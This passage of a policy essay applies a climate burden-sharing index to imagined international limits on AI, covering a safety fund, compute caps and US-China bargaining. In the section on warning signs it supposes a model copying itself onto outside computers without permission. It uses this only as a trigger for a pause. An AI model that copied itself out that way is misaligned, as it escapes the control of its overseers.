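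South Africa's version applied only to developed countries, so South Africa would have owed nothing, which made it much easier to support than the full index. The full index assigned South Africa 1.1 percent of the global burden in 2007, or about $7 billion a year if a climate programme had cost 1 percent of gross world product.

By autumn 2009, Baer had low expectations of the Copenhagen summit. The title of McGregor and Baer (2009) begins "What we need from the Copenhagen Climate Summit" and ends "and are unlikely to get!" They were right, as the summit produced the Copenhagen Accord, a short political statement to which countries attached targets they chose themselves.

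Some governments did not fully embrace even the Copenhagen Accord. India wrote in March 2010 that it would "stand by" the accord on the understanding that it was not legally binding, according to IISD (2010), a research institute that follows the negotiations. Widener Law's *China and India Agree to Copenhagen Accord* (2010) notes that China and India agreed only to be "listed" and did not declare full "association" with the accord.

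The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept self-chosen targets. Each country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and no formula sets its size. Governments still invoke "common but differentiated responsibilities", but have never negotiated a precise definition of it.

### Why it was hard to accept

The American share was the most obvious obstacle. Americans emit about 17 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person each year. The latest calculation from the index's successor puts their fair share for 2035 at a cut of 29 to 38 tonnes per person below the baseline. The United States would have to eliminate all its own emissions and also pay for cuts abroad of another 12 to 21 tonnes per American.

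In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. The index partly meets this objection because it gives China and India obligations too, but those obligations were a problem for both countries.

The 1992 climate convention gives heavier duties to a fixed list of developed countries, Annex I, which does not include China or India. Under the index, every country with some people above the development threshold has an obligation. Baer wrote in a 2012 abstract on the Greenhouse Development Rights website that this would end "the sharp distinction" between Annex I and other countries. The Climate Equity Reference Project presents the absence of fixed lists as an advantage, because obligations can change with the world economy.

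For China, that meant giving up the protection of a list and accepting an obligation that would grow with its economy. Campaign groups calculated in 2015 that China's fair share for 2025 was a cut of 1.3 to 1.7 tonnes per person, depending on the settings. Their new figure for 2035 is more than twice as large, at 2.8 to 4.2 tonnes. The American figure rose by less than 50% over the same ten years.

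India's share under the index was tiny, so money can't have been the main reason for India's caution. But accepting even a small obligation would have meant accepting the principle that the obligation should rise as Indians became richer.

Poor countries had the most to gain, if rich countries paid. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance, but they did not reach that sum until at least 2022, and much of it was loans. Oxfam estimates that the real value of the 2022 assistance was only $28 to $35 billion. At the 2024 talks in Baku, developing countries asked for about $1.3 trillion a year and accepted a target of $300 billion by 2035. ZNetwork blames this lack of money for the weak pledges under the Paris Agreement. A government offered payments for supporting a limit on AI would have good reason to ask for the money first.

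### Grading the pledges

Once countries could set their own targets, campaigners began using the index to grade them. The Civil Society Equity Review's *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025) is the eleventh report in an annual series. According to CIDSE's announcement of the report, it was released on 12 November, during the climate talks in Belém, Brazil, and over 350 organizations endorsed it.

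The reviewers use two sets of settings. One counts emissions from 1850 and gives high incomes a lot of extra weight, while the other counts from 1950 and gives them less. Both exempt people below a development threshold, who make up about 60 percent of the world's population. The table compares the resulting fair shares with countries' pledges, in tonnes per person below the baseline in 2035.

| | Fair share | Pledge |
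|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.6–38.2 | 12.3–13.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.7–35.3 | 22.3 |
| Japan | 18.4–22.7 | 5.4 |
| European Union | 14.4–14.7 | 5.1–5.8 |
| Brazil | 3.7–4.0 | 0.0 |
| China | 2.8–4.2 | 2.9–3.2 |

The American pledge dates from the Biden administration. China and the European Union had not formally submitted theirs by the end of September 2025, so the reviewers graded the targets officials had indicated.

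The United States' pledge is less than half its fair share under either setting. China's pledge meets its fair share if the count starts in 1850 with heavy weight on high incomes, but falls short if the count starts in 1950. The same switch from 1950 to 1850 raises the United Arab Emirates' fair share by about half, because so many of its residents are rich.

The Civil Society Equity Review also checked what countries had done since 2015. The United States fell 36 billion tonnes short of its fair share over the decade, more than half the shortfall of the whole G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. China roughly met its share, and India exceeded its own by 2.5 billion tonnes.

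The reviewers measure each country's effort against a baseline projected in 2015, so a country also gets credit if its economy grew more slowly than they expected. This weakness in the figures would be worse for AI, because nobody in 2015 could have accurately projected the number of AI chips in the world in 2025.

The grades don't seem to have had much effect on the countries that did worst. The reviewers say rich countries' pledges have consistently fallen short since 2015, and that those countries haven't acknowledged the gap. President Trump has also twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement. At the June 2026 climate talks, Climate Action Network's *ECO 8, SB64*, a newsletter for delegates, still called on rich countries to deliver their "fair shares" of cuts and finance.

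### What governments say about limiting AI

The American and Chinese presidents responded quickly to the AI laboratories' call for a slower pace in September 2026. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China. At a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi Jinping offered developing economies a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, adds that the executive who proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

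Expectations for the presidents' meeting in Washington later that month were mixed. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but cooperation on the most dangerous risks possible. A former Trump administration official told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*).

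The Xi-Trump summit produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies, a two-month extension of the trade truce and a promise to meet again in China within two months. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither government intended to slow down and that the rest of the world was not part of the conversation. An incident line is worth having, but it requires no cuts and has hardly any costs, so it creates no burden for an index to divide among countries.

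American AI may slow down a little anyway. García Herrero reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres. If the United States later joined a cap, its negotiators could include the blocked projects in the American baseline and claim credit for not building them.

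Other governments have mostly talked about access to AI. In June 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organization. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that the G7 was meanwhile discussing which "trusted partners" should have access to the leading American models. A government that doubts it would make the G7's list has more to gain from a free Chinese model today than from an exemption from a hypothetical safety fund.

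The priorities are similar at the United Nations. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. The G77, a group of developing countries, has long made the same demand for technology in general. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, whereas the first in the series, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit.

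Developing countries would not necessarily oppose a limit. India, Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. But an index that only exempted them from payments would leave out most of what they have been asking for. ORF Middle East, a think tank, expects the United States and China to keep setting the pace of AI development while middle powers compete over supply chains, access to models and governance.

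### Differentiated responsibilities for AI

Some proposals for governing AI already contain parts of the climate principle. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations that allows for countries' different levels of development. It devotes a section to giving all countries an equal chance to develop and use AI, and it criticizes export controls as "zero-sum" thinking. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme that produced it.

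This is close to the right to development, but it falls well short of an index. The framework's chapter on responsibilities covers the roles of different "stakeholders" in AI governance, while the GDR index gives each country a percentage. The World Internet Conference also cites a report by the UN Secretary-General on "voluntary" ways to finance AI capacity in poorer countries. Under an index, contributions would be obligatory, and a government that paid half of its share would be in arrears.

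Vague language helps diplomats reach agreement. China can support "equality of development" for every country without saying how much it owes, and the United States can support capacity-building without admitting that its companies created a danger. If an agreement put a number on either commitment, some governments would probably not sign it.

### A formula that governments already use

Governments accept a formula for sharing one global expense, the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly sets each member's share mainly by national income, with a discount for countries where income per person is low. No member pays more than 22 percent, a ceiling that the United States negotiated down from 25 percent in 2000. China's share is now about 20 percent.

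The UN formula resembles the capacity half of the index but has no responsibility half. Under a capacity-only version of the index, the United States would pay $2.1 billion and China $1.8 billion toward the hypothetical $10 billion AI safety fund. The American share would be 20.6 percent, just under the UN's ceiling, so Congress would at least find it familiar.

With equal weight on responsibility, the American share was 52.8 percent, or $5.3 billion. Suppose American negotiators accepted that version on condition that the 22 percent ceiling applied. The United States would pay $2.2 billion, and the other countries would have to cover the remaining $3.1 billion of its share. If they did so in proportion to their index shares, China's bill would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. China would then pay more than the United States for the safety of an industry in which American companies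 have most of the computing power.

China would be unlikely to agree to that. It could ask for its own ceiling, but each new ceiling would shift more of the cost to Europe and Japan. A compromise on the capacity-only version seems more likely because the two largest payers would owe similar amounts, although this version would drop the principle that those who created the risk should pay more.

### Would China accept second place?

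A cap on computing power would be much harder to agree on than a fund. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides.

Some evidence supports the first part of the argument. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which an American visitor remarked that Washington and Moscow had needed more than ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social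 media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

For decades China lived with a far smaller nuclear arsenal than America's. But when the first Trump administration wanted it to join arms control talks with Russia, China declined, on the grounds that its arsenal was so much smaller. This suggests that a Chinese government might tolerate an American lead in AI that it expected to close, but refuse to sign a treaty that made the lead permanent.

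Payments under the index would not answer this objection. In the earlier example of a cap on chips, countries had to cut their combined total by 40 percent, or 20 million units. If each country switched off 40 percent of its own chips and settled the difference in cash, at the assumed price of $10,000 a unit, China would be the one paying.

| | Chips switched off (millions) | Index share of the cut (millions) | Payment |
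|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 10.6 | receives $38 billion |
| China | 2.0 | 3.0 | pays $10 billion |

China would have to pay and would still have only about a seventh of America's computing power. It would pay under all six versions of the index worked out above, because its share of the burden is always at least 11 percent and its assumed share of the chips is 10 percent. If it actually has 15 percent of the chips, it would roughly break even when capacity and responsibility are weighted equally.

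The United States could offer China a payment outside the index, but the treaty would still forbid China from spending it on catching up.

A common limit on how capable a model anyone could train would meet the objection better. American companies would have to stop at the limit while China caught up, so its second place would be temporary. But Trump's stated reason for rejecting a slowdown is that America must stay ahead. No way of dividing the burden can satisfy both a Chinese government that refuses to be second forever and an American government that insists on staying first.

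The remaining option is to threaten to restrict Chinese AI, most obviously by cutting off its chips, but China has been in no hurry to buy American ones. Washington lifted its outright ban on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, subject to a 25 percent export tax. Months later, according to The Washington Times, the US commerce secretary testified that no sales had gone through and that China's own policy was an obstacle. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that American controls had greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, which conflicts with the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology.

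The threat is fairly weak because China is already learning to do without what would be withheld. Cutting off foreign memory chips would hurt more, given how much Huawei's output depends on them, but it would need South Korea's help and would confirm Yuyuan Tantian's warning. Thorbecke instead recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest so that neither side can use existential risks as leverage. Goldstein and Salib are probably right about what China would refuse, but it is much less clear that throttling would change its mind.

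### Starting without shares

Several proposals would postpone the question of who bears the burden. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries could agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also thinks a deal needs mutual self-interest more than trust. It warns that important groups may ignore pacing until the American or Chinese government treats it as at least a possibility.

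Countries give up almost nothing by agreeing on a warning sign. Suppose the two countries promised to stop training for three months if any model copied itself on to outside computers without permission. They could sign without knowing which of them would lose more, because that would depend on whose laboratory was training the more valuable model at the time. Once a pause was triggered, the companies with idle data centres would ask for compensation, and the country with more at stake would have a reason to argue that it was a false alarm. Negotiators would find it easier to agree on each country's share of the cost in advance, while that cost was still hypothetical.

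### A yardstick that nobody has signed

Supporters of the index can reply that it can be used without governments' agreement. The equity reviews have graded climate pledges for a decade without any government's permission, and researchers could do the same for AI. If the United States offered $1 billion to a $10 billion safety fund, researchers could show that this was less than half of what it owed, even under the version of the index most favourable to it. An offer of $3 billion would be harder to grade, because it would be more than the country owed if only capacity counted, but less if responsibility were given much weight.

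The yardstick is less useful for a country when different versions of the index give very different results, and the countries this affects are not the same for AI as for climate. In the 2025 climate review, the two estimates of the European Union's fair share differ by only 2 percent. For the AI fund, the Union's bill ranges from $200 million to $1.9 billion, because it has high income but very little frontier computing power. A European government could pay almost any amount in that range and cite a version of the index that supported it. China's bill ranges only from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion, so the index would be more useful for judging China's contribution than Europe's.

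The choice of settings would also affect which governments took the grades seriously. The Civil Society Equity Review acknowledges that the underlying calculator allows settings that are "not defensibly fair". Its members chose which ones to use, and most of them are campaign groups with strong views on what rich countries owe, which gives rich countries a reason to doubt the results. China would have a similar reason to doubt an AI review by American think tanks alone. A review would be more persuasive if researchers from several countries, including China, agreed on a range of settings before anyone calculated the results.

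Reviewers currently have little to grade, because no government has pledged to limit its frontier training and most laboratories keep their compute secret. Climate reviewers, by contrast, have official pledges and public emissions data. Reviewers of AI limits could begin with the money governments spend on testing AI models and on safety research, and compare each country's part of the total with its share under the index. This would not slow anyone's AI development, but it would require governments to publish what they spend, and it would give negotiators worked figures to argue over if a serious limit came up for discussion.
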